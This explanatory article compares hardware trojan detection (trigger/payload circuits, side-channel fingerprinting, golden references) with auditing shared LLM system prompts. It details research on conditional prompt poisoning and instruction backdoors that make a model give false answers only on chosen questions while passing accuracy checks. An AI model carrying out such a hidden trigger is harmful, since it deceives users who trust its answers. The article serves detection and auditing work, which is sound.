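# Hardware trojan detection and the audit of third-party system prompts for hidden triggers

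## Hidden triggers in chips and in prompts

A hardware trojan is a malicious modification of a chip's circuit. It usually has a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (the harm it then does, such as leaking an encryption key or shutting the chip down). Until the trigger fires, the chip works as specified. Engineers have looked for ways to detect these trojans since the 2000s, because few companies now design and manufacture a chip without outside help.

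Users of language models face a similar problem. Many give a model standing instructions that a stranger wrote, and those can include an instruction that takes effect only on certain questions. A user who tests the assistant only on other questions will find nothing wrong. Whether chip inspectors' methods can help depends on what each method requires, which in turn depends on how chips are made.

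### From specification to finished chip

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes how a chip is designed and made. The design begins as a specification, which states what the chip should do and how much power and area it may use. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A software tool converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other tools then position the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric description of the whole chip. The layout goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips, which are then packaged, assembled into devices and sold.

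*Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2017) explains that a large chip contains tens of functional blocks, and that the design house typically buys most of them from outside vendors. These third-party cores may be code ("soft" cores), netlists ("firm" cores) or finished pieces of layout ("hard" cores), and each enters the design at the matching stage. Some design houses also pay an outside firm to add the wiring that makes a chip testable, and that firm has access to the entire design.

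The list of possible attackers is therefore long. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) names core vendors, employees, design software, mask suppliers and foundries. (A mask is the stencil through which a foundry prints one layer of a chip.) In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST and the University of Maryland argue that an attacker can insert a trojan only during design, integration of the bought-in blocks, or manufacturing. Other authors also include assembly and packaging. A thief could also swap genuine chips for altered ones in transit, though someone must still have made the altered ones.

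Rekhi and colleagues also rank the attackers. A conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The scores only give an order, so a score of 8 does not mean the threat is a third larger than at 6.

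No one knows how often any of this happens. In January 2023 Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed trojan outside the laboratory, but they noted that a company that found an infected chip might well keep quiet about it. The best-known suspicion, that a trojan stopped a Syrian radar system from warning of an airstrike, remains speculation. Almost everything known about detection therefore comes from trojans that researchers built themselves, many of them from Trust-Hub, a public collection of more than 120 infected test circuits.

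### Trigger and payload in a small circuit

*Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, by Jain, Zhou and Guin, shows a trojan that needs only two gates. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all of its inputs are 1. The attacker connects its inputs to wires inside the chip that seldom carry a 1. The payload is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The attacker cuts a wire in the original circuit and inserts the OR gate there, with the original signal on one input and the trigger's output on the other. While the trigger outputs 0, the OR gate passes the original signal unchanged. When the trigger outputs 1, the OR gate outputs 1 regardless of the original signal.

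Such a trigger is hard to find by accident. Suppose each trigger wire carries a 1 in 10% of input patterns, independently of the others. With four wires, the trigger fires on average once in 10,000 input patterns, and with eight, once in 100 million. Even when the trigger fires, a tester may see nothing. The OR gate changes nothing if the original signal was already 1, and if it was 0, the wrong value still has to travel through the remaining gates to an output pin.

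A trigger of this kind is combinational, meaning it depends only on the values present at one moment. A sequential trigger also contains memory, so it also depends on earlier events. In one version, a counter advances each time the rare condition occurs, and the payload acts only when the counter is full. In another, a single occurrence of the condition starts a countdown. One Trust-Hub circuit, which Nahiyan and colleagues use as a test case, sits in an encryption core and fires after the core receives four particular messages in the right order. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes a trigger that counts a neural network's computations on the chip that runs it. In a self-driving car, such a counter could delay the fault until a certain mileage, when a mechanic would probably blame wear.

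Analog triggers use physical quantities instead of logic values. Jain and colleagues describe a design by Yang and colleagues in which a capacitor gains a little charge each time a neighbouring wire switches, and the charge then leaks away. Charge builds up only when the wire switches often enough to outpace the leak, and the payload acts once the capacitor passes a certain voltage. Jain and colleagues point out that this amounts to a sequential trigger built from a capacitor and a few transistors, with no counter for an inspector to find.

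Some trojans have no trigger. The first detailed taxonomy, by Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic, classifies trojans by their physical characteristics (such as size or how widely their parts are scattered over the chip), activation and action, and it lists "always on" as a type of activation. An attacker might, for example, thin a wire so that it fails early, which adds no gate and needs no signal. Later taxonomies added the stage of insertion and the location on the chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues object that such lists keep growing without helping defenders decide what to do, and they prefer to classify trojans by whether the attacker needed to understand the design. Understanding the design lets an attacker aim a trojan at a known function. Without it, an attacker can still attach a gate to a random wire but cannot predict the damage, and the trigger may never fire.

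### Three ways of looking

Ordinary factory tests are a poor defence against trojans because they look for manufacturing defects. Engineers derive the tests from a netlist that contains no trojan, so even a test set that covers every possible defect may never exercise the added gates. In the University of Florida lecture *Hardware Trojan*, Tehranipoor (2021) distinguishes checking for bugs against a finite specification from checking for malice, which requires ruling out unwanted functions that cannot be completely listed. Detection methods for finished chips fall into three overlapping families.

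Side-channel analysis measures a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw, delay or electromagnetic emission. A trojan's extra gates draw current and slow down neighbouring signals even when its payload is inactive, so an inspector can look for the trojan without firing its trigger. But small physical differences between chips made from the same design, called process variation, can hide a small trojan.

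Logic testing feeds the chip chosen inputs and checks its outputs, to try to activate the trigger. It works well even with process variation and tiny trojans, but testing every input is impractical. An adder with 65 input bits has about 3.7 × 10^19 input combinations, which would take over 11,000 years to test at 100 million tests a second.

The third family of methods compares the suspect item with a golden reference, which is a chip, design file or model of behaviour known to be clean. For example, an inspector can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and check the images against the trusted layout, though this destroys the chip.

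Most side-channel tests also need a golden reference, because an inspector can learn little from a power reading without knowing how much a clean chip would draw. *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, 2010) describes how researchers obtain one. They measure a batch of chips, take a few apart to confirm that those are clean, and use the earlier measurements of those few as the standard. The rest of the batch still has to be compared with this standard, because an attacker may have altered only some of the chips.

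### When there is a trusted design, and when there is none

Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *Hardware Security*, set out two threat models in 2013 that still organise the field.

In the untrusted-foundry case, the buyer designed the chip, or at least trusts the design, and sends it out for manufacture. The foundry sees every layer and can add, remove or change gates by altering the masks. But the buyer has the layout file and can simulate it to predict correct behaviour. Anything in the finished chip that is not in the file is suspect. According to Rostami and colleagues, most detection techniques at the time addressed this case.

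A buyer is in a much weaker position when the core vendor is untrusted. The trojan is already in the code when it arrives, and the buyer has no earlier, clean version to compare it with. *Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a set of lecture notes from the University of New Mexico, adds that every chip made from the design carries the trojan. Comparing a chip with other chips or with its layout therefore won't reveal the trojan, because they all contain it.

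The buyer does have the specification, which Tehranipoor suggests the buyer could treat as golden. But it is a weak substitute, because a specification describes what a core must do and seldom rules out everything else it might do. A second, independent model of the same core would be better, since software could check whether the two are equivalent. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness* notes that such models are generally unavailable and expensive to develop, but names processor cores based on the open RISC-V design as an exception.

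There are more cases than these two. A table by Xiao and colleagues, which Tehranipoor reproduces, marks the core vendor, the chip developer and the foundry each as trusted or untrusted, which gives seven combinations with at least one untrusted party. In the worst combination, the buyer trusts none of the three. Anyone who buys a finished chip off the shelf is in this position and has neither the code nor the layout to consult.

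### System prompts and the people who share them

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software around a language model places before every user message. It might tell the model to act as a history tutor, keep its answers short and decline to write essays. The model f computes its reply, f(p, x), from the system prompt p and the user's question x. Changing p changes the assistant's behaviour without changing the model.

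Good prompts take effort to write, and people trade them. Pham and Le describe in *PARASITE* (2025) how users download ready-made system prompts from marketplaces such as FlowGPT and from open repositories. An author uploads the prompt, a platform hosts it and may filter it, and a user runs it. In conditional prompt poisoning, a malicious author writes the prompt so that the model misleads only on chosen queries and otherwise works normally. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions that give an AI agent a new ability, can spread in the same way.

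The terms used for hardware trojans apply easily to system prompts. In a prompt, the trigger is a kind of question, and the payload is the misleading answer. An auditor's options depend on how the prompt reaches the user.

A downloaded prompt is plain text, so the auditor can read all of it, delete a sentence and run the model again, or try it on a different model. A company that has bought a soft core is in a similar position. Both can inspect the whole suspect item, but neither has a clean original to compare it with. In the prompt's case, the only version is the one a stranger wrote.

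An auditor has much less access to a hosted assistant. OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by describing a task in ordinary language, and share them through a store. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites the company's figure of more than three million GPTs. The builder's instructions are hidden from other users to protect the builder's work, so an auditor can only send questions and read the answers. The nearest parallel is an off-the-shelf chip, but its owner can at least open it or put a probe on its power supply.

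Zhang and colleagues tested how well an ordinary quality check would expose a hidden instruction in a prompt. They wrote prompts for text-sorting tasks and added an instruction that forced a chosen label whenever a trigger was present. The trigger could be a particular word, a type of sentence structure or the topic of the text. With a trigger word in a task on film reviews, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label every time. On reviews without the trigger, it was right 96.0 or 96.1 percent of the time, depending on the label, against 96.0 percent with a prompt that had no hidden instruction. A user who measured accuracy would have had no reason for suspicion. The instruction was easier to detect in a spam-detection task, where Claude 3's accuracy on messages without the trigger fell from 94.3 percent to as low as 83.5. An auditor could notice a drop of that size, but would again need a golden reference,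 in this case the accuracy of a prompt without the hidden instruction.

### Nearest precedents

No published work appears to apply chip-trojan tests to system prompts, so applying them there rests on an analogy that still needs examination. The closest precedent concerns neural networks. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), by chip-security researchers at the University of Maryland, describes a company that buys a trained network from a vendor as it would buy a core. In the paper's example, the vendor of a face-recognition system for a locked building has secretly trained the system to admit a spy as well. Like an infected chip, such a network works correctly on the vast majority of inputs and misbehaves only under rare conditions.

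They also listed two differences that make the inspector's work harder, and both apply to a prompt running on a language model. A neural network makes occasional mistakes anyway, so a wrong output is weak evidence of malice, whereas a chip that adds two numbers wrongly is certainly faulty. And the buyer, who could not have built the network, has no equivalent of a golden chip to compare it with. Their assumption about triggers fits prompts less well. They expected the trigger to come from outside the normal run of inputs, like the spy's face, because testing would otherwise find it easily. A poisoned prompt can respond to a question that ordinary users ask, such as whom to vote for. An auditor who thinks of that question can test it in seconds, but has no list of questions to try.

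Most work connecting the two fields has applied language models to hardware trojans, rather than applying hardware trojan methods to prompts. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) used language models to find trojans in chip code, and *TrojanGYM* (2026) uses one to insert trojans that are harder for detectors to find.

### Scoring a test

Any such test can miss a malicious item or flag a clean one, and Rostami and colleagues give the standard measures of these errors for chips. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the test flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean items that the test wrongly flags. Judging a test requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, since a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

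Liu and colleagues reported that a filter screening inputs to a suspect network caught 99.8 percent of the trigger inputs but also rejected 12.2 percent of the legitimate ones. How useful such a filter is depends on how rare malicious inputs are. If a marketplace held 10,000 prompts, ten of them poisoned, a scanner with the same two rates would almost certainly flag all ten, along with about 1,200 harmless prompts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts would be poisoned.

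Some studies report precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. In the tests by Faruque and colleagues, GPT-4o had perfect scores on the original chip code. After the researchers altered the code, GPT-4o's precision stayed at 100 percent but its recall fell to 85.7 percent, so it missed one trojan in seven. Unlike the other measures, precision depends on the share of malicious items in the test. The imaginary scanner above has a precision below one percent on its marketplace, but would reach about 89 percent on a half-poisoned test set.

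## A marketplace prompt that misleads on chosen questions

Most of the evidence on conditional prompt poisoning comes from one study by Viet Pham, an independent researcher, and Thai Le of Indiana University. The first version, *CAIN* (Pham and Le, 2025), describes the threat and reports most of the experiments. Pham and Le retitled the study *SPECTRE* in a January 2026 revision and presented the final version, *PARASITE*, in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

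### The threat

In the study, an attacker writes the prompt, a platform hosts it and a user runs it. The attacker does not need access to the model's internals, only the ability to send questions to a model and read the answers while preparing the prompt. The victims may include people who have never visited a marketplace, since services that bundle several chatbots use some marketplace prompts as defaults.

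Pham and Le define the threat using two sets of questions. The target set contains one question and its paraphrases, and the benign set contains other questions. Under a poisoned prompt p, the reply f(p, x) is wrong when the question x is in the target set and right when x is in the benign set. The prompt must also look harmless, so they limit how closely its text may resemble the target question.

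Pham and Le call an attack untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the model has to give one particular false answer. Someone trying to influence a vote would want a targeted attack. Correct answers to all other questions hide the attack, and Pham and Le argue that a user who has received hundreds of them will also be more likely to believe the false one.

### How the test worked

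For the untargeted attack, Pham and Le took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. For each open model, they chose 100 questions that the model answered correctly under an ordinary hand-written prompt, so that they could attribute later errors to the poisoned prompt. They then built a separate poisoned prompt for each question, using ten paraphrases of that question and 20 benign questions.

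The researchers tested the prompts on questions not used to build them: 100 new paraphrases of each target question (although an appendix also gives the number as ten) and 1,000 new benign questions. Testing on the original questions would have made a prompt that worked only on the ten original phrasings look as dangerous as one that worked however a user phrased the question. The model had originally got half of the benign questions wrong, which helps explain why benign scores are often far below 100 even with a clean prompt.

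The main measure is the F1 score, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. Precision P is here the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Austrian" and the model replies "Austrian physicist", then P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale used below. A reply of "German" scores 0. Pham and Le treated an answer as wrong at 20 or below and as right at 45 or above. For short answers, F1 is a rough guide to the share of correct replies, but a correct reply inside a long sentence can score well under 50.

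### Results by model

The table gives average F1 scores from Pham and Le for the untargeted attack, rounded to one decimal place. "Ordinary" means the hand-written prompt.

| Model | Target questions, ordinary prompt | Target questions, poisoned prompt | Benign questions, ordinary prompt | Benign questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
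| Llama3.1-8B | 99.8 | 27.5 | 64.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 100.0 | 32.3 | 54.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 95.0 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 56.8 |

Five of the six open models fell from near-perfect scores on the target questions to about 27 to 35. Llama2-7B is weaker evidence because it already scored badly on the paraphrases with the ordinary prompt.

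The errors can be hard to notice for someone who doesn't already know the answer. One target question asked for the nationality of Christian Doppler, the Austrian after whom the Doppler effect is named. Under a poisoned prompt, DeepSeek-7B described him as a German physicist and mathematician.

The attack worked less well on OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini lost 47 points on the target questions and GPT-4.1-nano only 13. Pham and Le attribute the limited success to the alignment of commercial systems, but they could afford only ten target questions in this test, so the differences between these three models may not mean much.

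### Forcing a particular false answer

For the targeted attack, Pham and Le used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on subjects such as health, history and politics that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They took ten questions per category (five for politics) and gave the model two possible answers to each, one true and one false.

The poisoned prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for giving the attacker's answer by about 22 points, from 51.3 with no system prompt to 73.0. Random guessing between two options would score about 50. DeepSeek-7B's score rose by about 20 points, from 39.4 to 58.9. Neither model did worse on the benign questions than it had with no system prompt.

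Pham and Le then tested the same prompts on questions with four options and on questions with none. With four options, DeepSeek-7B's score for the attacker's answer rose from 25.1 without a system prompt to 43.9 with the poisoned one. With free-text replies, it rose from 47.6 to 56.3. The free-text result is the least certain of these, since the gain is small and a program had to match each reply to the nearest listed option. Still, changing the question format does not seem to reliably stop the poisoned prompt from working.

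### The loss of accuracy on benign questions

The poison often damaged benign answers, though it is supposed to leave them alone. In the untargeted test, Llama2-13B lost 18 points on benign questions and Llama3.1-8B lost 19, compared with the ordinary prompt. The other open models lost between 6 and 9. In the abstract of *PARASITE*, Pham and Le call the degradation minimal, which is fair for GPT-4o-mini, whose benign score rose slightly, but not for those two Llama models.

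In *CAIN*, Pham and Le put the loss at 20 points for Llama2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the Qwen figure holds only in comparison with no system prompt. They suggested that the cause might be the small number of benign questions used to build the prompts. But using more benign questions on Llama2-13B did not improve performance, and they left the matter for future work.

Part of the loss may be due to wording. On Llama2-13B, the share of benign answers that exactly matched the reference fell by 25 points, more than the F1 score did. This would happen if the model more often added words to correct answers. The published averages don't distinguish such answers from real mistakes.

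Making the attack stronger also makes it easier to notice. When Pham and Le demanded more wrong answers on the target question, Qwen2.5-7B's target score fell from roughly 55 to 15, but its benign score also fell, from about 60 to 45. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack kept working while benign accuracy improved, so larger models seem to give an auditor less to notice.

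An auditor could catch a poisoned prompt by its lower score on benign questions if they had a clean version of the same prompt to compare it with. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would move the average by only a point or two, so even a loss of six points would stand out. But the buyer of a marketplace prompt has no clean version, and using the model with no system prompt as the baseline can mislead. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.3 on benign questions with no system prompt and only 56.7 with the ordinary, harmless one, while Pythia-12B scored 41.0 with no system prompt and 49.1 with the poisoned ones. An auditor who took a lower score as a sign of poison would have flagged the harmless prompt on Qwen and passed the poisoned ones on Pythia.

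### A trigger that no sentence states

The hidden instructions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for customised assistants include a sentence that states the trigger condition and what the model should do when it occurs. Anyone who can read the whole prompt has a chance of finding that sentence.

A prompt like those Pham and Le built need not mention the question it targets. The prompt in the Doppler example asks for precise, direct answers to general-knowledge questions and mentions neither Doppler nor nationality. To check this more widely, they measured the cosine similarity between successful prompts and their target questions, where 1 means that the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction and 0 means that the texts are unrelated. The averages for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were between 0.02 and 0.08.

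The trigger arises from the prompt and the model together. An inspector with a good enough microscope can find the AND gate in the two-gate trojan, but a prompt with an unstated trigger may contain no text that corresponds to the gate. An auditor can read every word and still not learn which question is affected, or whether any is. Pham and Le also tried existing automatic defences on the poisoned prompts, and none protected against them reliably.

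An unstated trigger may also explain some of the loss on benign inputs, because the model reads the same altered wording before every question. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, found no measurable loss on benign inputs across eighteen models when hidden text reached the model only after a stated trigger phrase. A stated trigger can still cause such a loss, as the drop in Claude 3's spam detection showed.

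The trigger also covers paraphrases. This makes the attack more useful, since the attacker cannot know how users will phrase a question, but it also helps the auditor somewhat. On the new paraphrases, the open models exactly matched the reference answer only 16 to 28 percent of the time. An auditor who asked about Doppler's nationality would probably get a wrong answer without using the attacker's wording, and could ask again under an ordinary prompt to check whether the model knew the right one. This is much easier than producing the exact bit pattern that triggers a trojan in a chip, but the auditor still has to think of asking about Doppler.

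### Newer models

All the models in the study are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 and Pythia date from 2023, and the largest open model had 32 billion parameters. No published replication appears to use a model released in 2026.

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) provides the closest evidence on recent models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler put a short, irrelevant story before a moral question and reworded the story sentence by sentence without changing its meaning. Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94 percent probability after the original story and "yes" with 99.93 percent probability after a reworded one. Neither version included an instruction on what to answer.

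Their explanation is that many weak influences add up. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that

ℓ ≈ β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ

where β₀ is a starting value and each other term depends only on how one sentence is worded. Across their experiments on sixteen open models, sums of this kind typically explained about three quarters of the variation between prompts. The change in Qwen3-8B's answer multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 22,000. Spread evenly over the story's six sentences, that is a factor of only about five per sentence. An auditor who examined the sentences one at a time might find nothing remarkable in any of them.

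Boix-Adsera and Tessler report the effect in frontier reasoning models too, and found that wording chosen to steer one model often steers others in the same direction. If poisoned prompts behave similarly, an auditor who runs a suspect prompt on a second model and gets the same answers cannot conclude that the prompt is clean.

This makes it more plausible that unstated triggers could work on current models, but it is not a replication. The experiments concern preferences, moral judgements and a question about consciousness, rather than facts with a known answer. Unlike conditional poisoning, they also do not require the model's other answers to stay the same.

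## Measuring power draw against known-good chips

In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) tested chips for the current that a trojan's gates draw even while dormant. (An IC, or integrated circuit, is a chip.) Tehranipoor and Koushanfar credit them as the first to look for a trojan's share of a chip's power consumption. Agrawal's team adapted the idea from code-breaking, where attackers measure a chip's power draw to work out the encryption key inside it. A similar test for prompts would help auditors because they would not have to guess the question that fires the trigger.

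### From a few chips to a fingerprint

The test suits a buyer who trusts the design but not the foundry. The inspector takes a few chips from a batch, feeds each one the same random inputs and records its power draw over time as a trace. By repeating the measurements, the inspector learns how much a single chip's traces vary (measurement noise) and how much the typical trace varies from chip to chip (process variation).

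The inspector records a trace of the power that a few chips draw while processing a set of inputs, then takes those chips apart to confirm that they are clean. If they are, their average trace and the normal spread around it form the fingerprint of the design. The inspector then feeds the same inputs to each remaining chip and uses a statistical test to decide whether its trace lies within the normal spread. Any chip whose trace lies outside it is suspect. The test does not damage the chips, so the buyer can still use those that pass.

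The test cannot find a trojan that a core vendor put in the design, because its power draw becomes part of the fingerprint.

### Why averaging is not enough

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar list four parts of each power measurement. Let xᵢⱼ(t) be the power that chip i draws at time t in the j-th repeat of the measurement. Then

xᵢⱼ(t) = s(t) + vᵢ(t) + eᵢⱼ(t) + τᵢ(t)

Here s is the normal signal, which is the same for every chip of the design. The process variation vᵢ differs between chips but stays fixed for any one chip. The measurement noise eᵢⱼ differs in every repeat. The trojan's contribution τᵢ is zero in a clean chip.

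If the inspector averages m repeats, the standard deviation of the noise (its typical distance from zero) shrinks by a factor of √m. The other three terms don't change. Suppose a chip draws about 100 milliwatts at some moment, with a standard deviation of 5 milliwatts for measurement noise and 2 for process variation, and a trojan adds 0.3 milliwatts. In a single reading, the noise hides the trojan. Averaging 10,000 readings reduces the noise to 5/√10,000 = 0.05 milliwatts, a sixth of the trojan's contribution. But a clean chip that draws 2 milliwatts more than its neighbours will do so in every reading, and the inspector cannot tell that excess from a trojan using the average alone.

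Agrawal and colleagues dealt with process variation by using the shape of the whole trace. They applied the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which breaks the differences between chips into separate patterns:

vᵢ(t) = zᵢ₁φ₁(t) + zᵢ₂φ₂(t) + zᵢ₃φ₃(t) + …

Each φ is a pattern over time, and each z is the amount of that pattern in chip i. Clean chips vary a lot in the first few patterns and very little in the later ones. A trojan's contribution to power draw rarely has the same shape as ordinary process variation, so some of that contribution appears in patterns where clean chips are nearly identical.

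Suppose the chip also draws about 100 milliwatts at a second moment. Leaky transistors raise a chip's power draw at both moments, so the difference between the two averaged readings might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 milliwatts across clean chips. If the trojan adds its 0.3 milliwatts only at the second moment, it changes that difference by three standard deviations, even though neither reading looks unusual on its own.

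### Results in simulation

Jin and Makris's *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* describes the 2007 experiments. Agrawal and colleagues added trojans to circuits for RSA, a common encryption method. The trojans took up 0.01 to 1.4 percent of the circuit's area. The researchers randomly altered the properties of the gates, at three levels of severity, to imitate process variation. Simply comparing traces did not work because the trojans drew so little power, but the Karhunen–Loève expansion let the researchers detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

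All of this took place in simulation. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine object in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* (2017) that the simulations left out effects such as measurement noise. Leaving out noise may matter less than it seems, since an inspector can reduce it by taking more readings. It is harder to know whether process variation in real chips is as orderly as in the simulated ones.

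Jin and Makris doubted that power measurements would find small trojans once process variation reached 7.5 percent in either direction, which they considered about the upper limit for factories of the time. They proposed measuring delays instead, because a trojan that adds almost nothing to a chip's total power can noticeably slow the one path it sits on. In simulations with variation of up to 7.5 percent, they collected 10,432 path delays from each chip and detected all 600 chips containing a small trojan that sat on a signal path and filled only 0.13 percent of the circuit. A trojan's size is a poor guide to how easily an inspector will find it. Another trojan, a counter, was almost six times larger but only monitored a signal without altering it, and Jin and Makris concluded that the delay method needed further development for trojans of that kind.

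### Where to set the threshold

The inspector also has to decide how unusual a chip must be to count as suspect. In the two-moment example, suppose the difference between readings follows a bell curve. If the inspector flags every chip more than 0.2 milliwatts above the average, the test catches 84 percent of infected chips and wrongly flags 2.3 percent of clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.3 milliwatts reduces false alarms to 0.13 percent, but the test then misses half the infected chips.

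In *DISTROY*, Gwon, Kung and Vlah suggest testing several chips from the same production process and rejecting the group if enough of them exceed the threshold. With the 0.2-milliwatt threshold, rejecting a group of six when at least two chips exceed it would detect an infected group more than 99.9 percent of the time and reject a clean group about 0.7 percent of the time. This works only if all six chips contain the trojan. In the paper's simulations of a 100-gate circuit, a two-of-six rule produced no false negatives, even when the trojan was a single gate.

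### Detecting a trojan at rest

The method's main advantage is that the trigger does not have to fire. Gwon and colleagues explain that a dormant trojan still uses power because it may run a clock or a small circuit that checks for the trigger condition, and even a gate whose inputs never change leaks some current.

A gate's leakage current depends on its inputs. In the figures that Gwon and colleagues cite, a two-input NAND gate (which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1) leaks 0.2 nanoamperes on average when both inputs are 0 and 13.1 when both are 1. An inspector can therefore choose inputs that leave most of the genuine gates in their low-leakage states, so that a trojan's leakage is a larger share of the total. These inputs don't need to include the attacker's bit pattern.

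### Tests on physical chips

Lecomte and colleagues tested the idea on 24 FPGA boards. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit a user can rewire after manufacture, so the researchers could measure the same chip with and without a trojan. They spread 60 ring oscillators across each chip. A ring oscillator is a small loop of gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1, more slowly when the local supply voltage drops. Zhang and Tehranipoor had earlier proposed, in *RON*, using such a network to measure power use in different parts of a chip and comparing the readings with those from golden chips.

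The researchers used a 64-bit register as a stand-in for a trojan and first left it idle. Each oscillator normally took about 6,700 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per cycle. Adding the idle register lengthened the cycle by 150 picoseconds at the nearest oscillator and by about 20 elsewhere. Switching the register on added only another 5 to 9 picoseconds. In this experiment, the trojan's presence had a much larger effect than its activity, which supports looking for trojans while they are idle.

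The measurements also confirm that averaging reduces the noise in repeated readings but not the differences between boards. Individual readings varied by 12 to 13 picoseconds, which averaging 1,000 repeats would reduce to about 0.4. But the same oscillators differed by more than 500 picoseconds between two boards, about 25 times the trojan's effect on most of the chip.

Lecomte and colleagues therefore averaged over chips as well as over readings. They assumed that a foundry would infect a whole production lot, because altering a single chip is unrealistic. Averaging over the lot shrinks random differences between chips but preserves the effect of a trojan present in every chip. If one oscillator's cycle varied by 100 picoseconds from chip to chip, the average over 100 chips would vary by only 10 picoseconds, and a 150-picosecond shift caused by a trojan would be obvious.

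If each of the 60 oscillator comparisons had a 5 percent false alarm rate and the comparisons were independent, a clean lot would fail at least one about 95 percent of the time. Lecomte and colleagues instead looked for oscillators that stood out from the rest, assuming that a small trojan affects only a few. When they compared an infected lot with a clean one, the oscillator beside the trojan clearly stood out.

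This approach evaluates a lot as a whole and cannot show that an individual chip is free of trojans. The buyer must also verify that a first lot is clean, and the designer must build in the oscillators, which with their supporting circuits used about 3.2 percent of the FPGA's resources.

More recently, *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) trained neural networks to distinguish clean circuits from infected ones by the frequencies in an FPGA's power traces. It used frequencies because a trojan that contains a counter adds power at frequencies related to the chip's clock. Average accuracy across eight dormant trojans was 89.6 percent. It ranged from 77.3 percent for a trojan that leaks an encryption key through small changes in current to 100 percent for one that contains a free-running counter.

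An inspector using this method needs clean chips only for training. But Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each trojan on traces from that trojan, which an inspector could not do for an unknown trojan. The traces for each trojan also came from a single FPGA, so they contained no natural variation between chips. When the researchers added artificial variation of 20 percent, average accuracy fell to 80.4 percent. Some methods need no known-good, or "golden", chip, but *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) reports that most detectors based on electromagnetic emission still need golden data or labelled training examples.

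### What a prompt offers instead

A prompt has no equivalent of process variation, the term vᵢ that made the chip test difficult, because every copy of a text file is identical. The model's answers may still vary from run to run, since the software usually picks each word at random from the probabilities the model computes. But this variation behaves like measurement noise, and an auditor can average it out.

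Chips in a batch share a design, so an auditor can learn the normal signal s from a few verified ones. Each marketplace prompt has its own design, and if one copy is poisoned, they all are. An auditor can therefore measure s + τ precisely but has no clean copy from which to learn s. The lack of a clean copy also makes it hard to interpret the loss of accuracy on benign questions that Pham and Le reported.

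Measuring the electricity or time that a model uses to read a prompt would not help an auditor much. Both depend mainly on the prompt's length, which the auditor can already see. A hidden instruction makes a prompt longer, but no one knows how long a third party's prompt ought to be. A prompt with an unstated trigger may contain no extra text.

The model's internal calculations are more like a side channel. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations or hidden states, and attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can record all of these.

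Just as a dormant trojan can affect a chip's power draw, an instruction that does not apply to the user's question can leave some trace in the model's activations, because the model processes the whole system prompt whatever the user asks. An auditor still needs to know which traces are normal. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to find out, some for backdoors trained into the model and others for instructions in the text it reads.

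### Backdoors trained into the model

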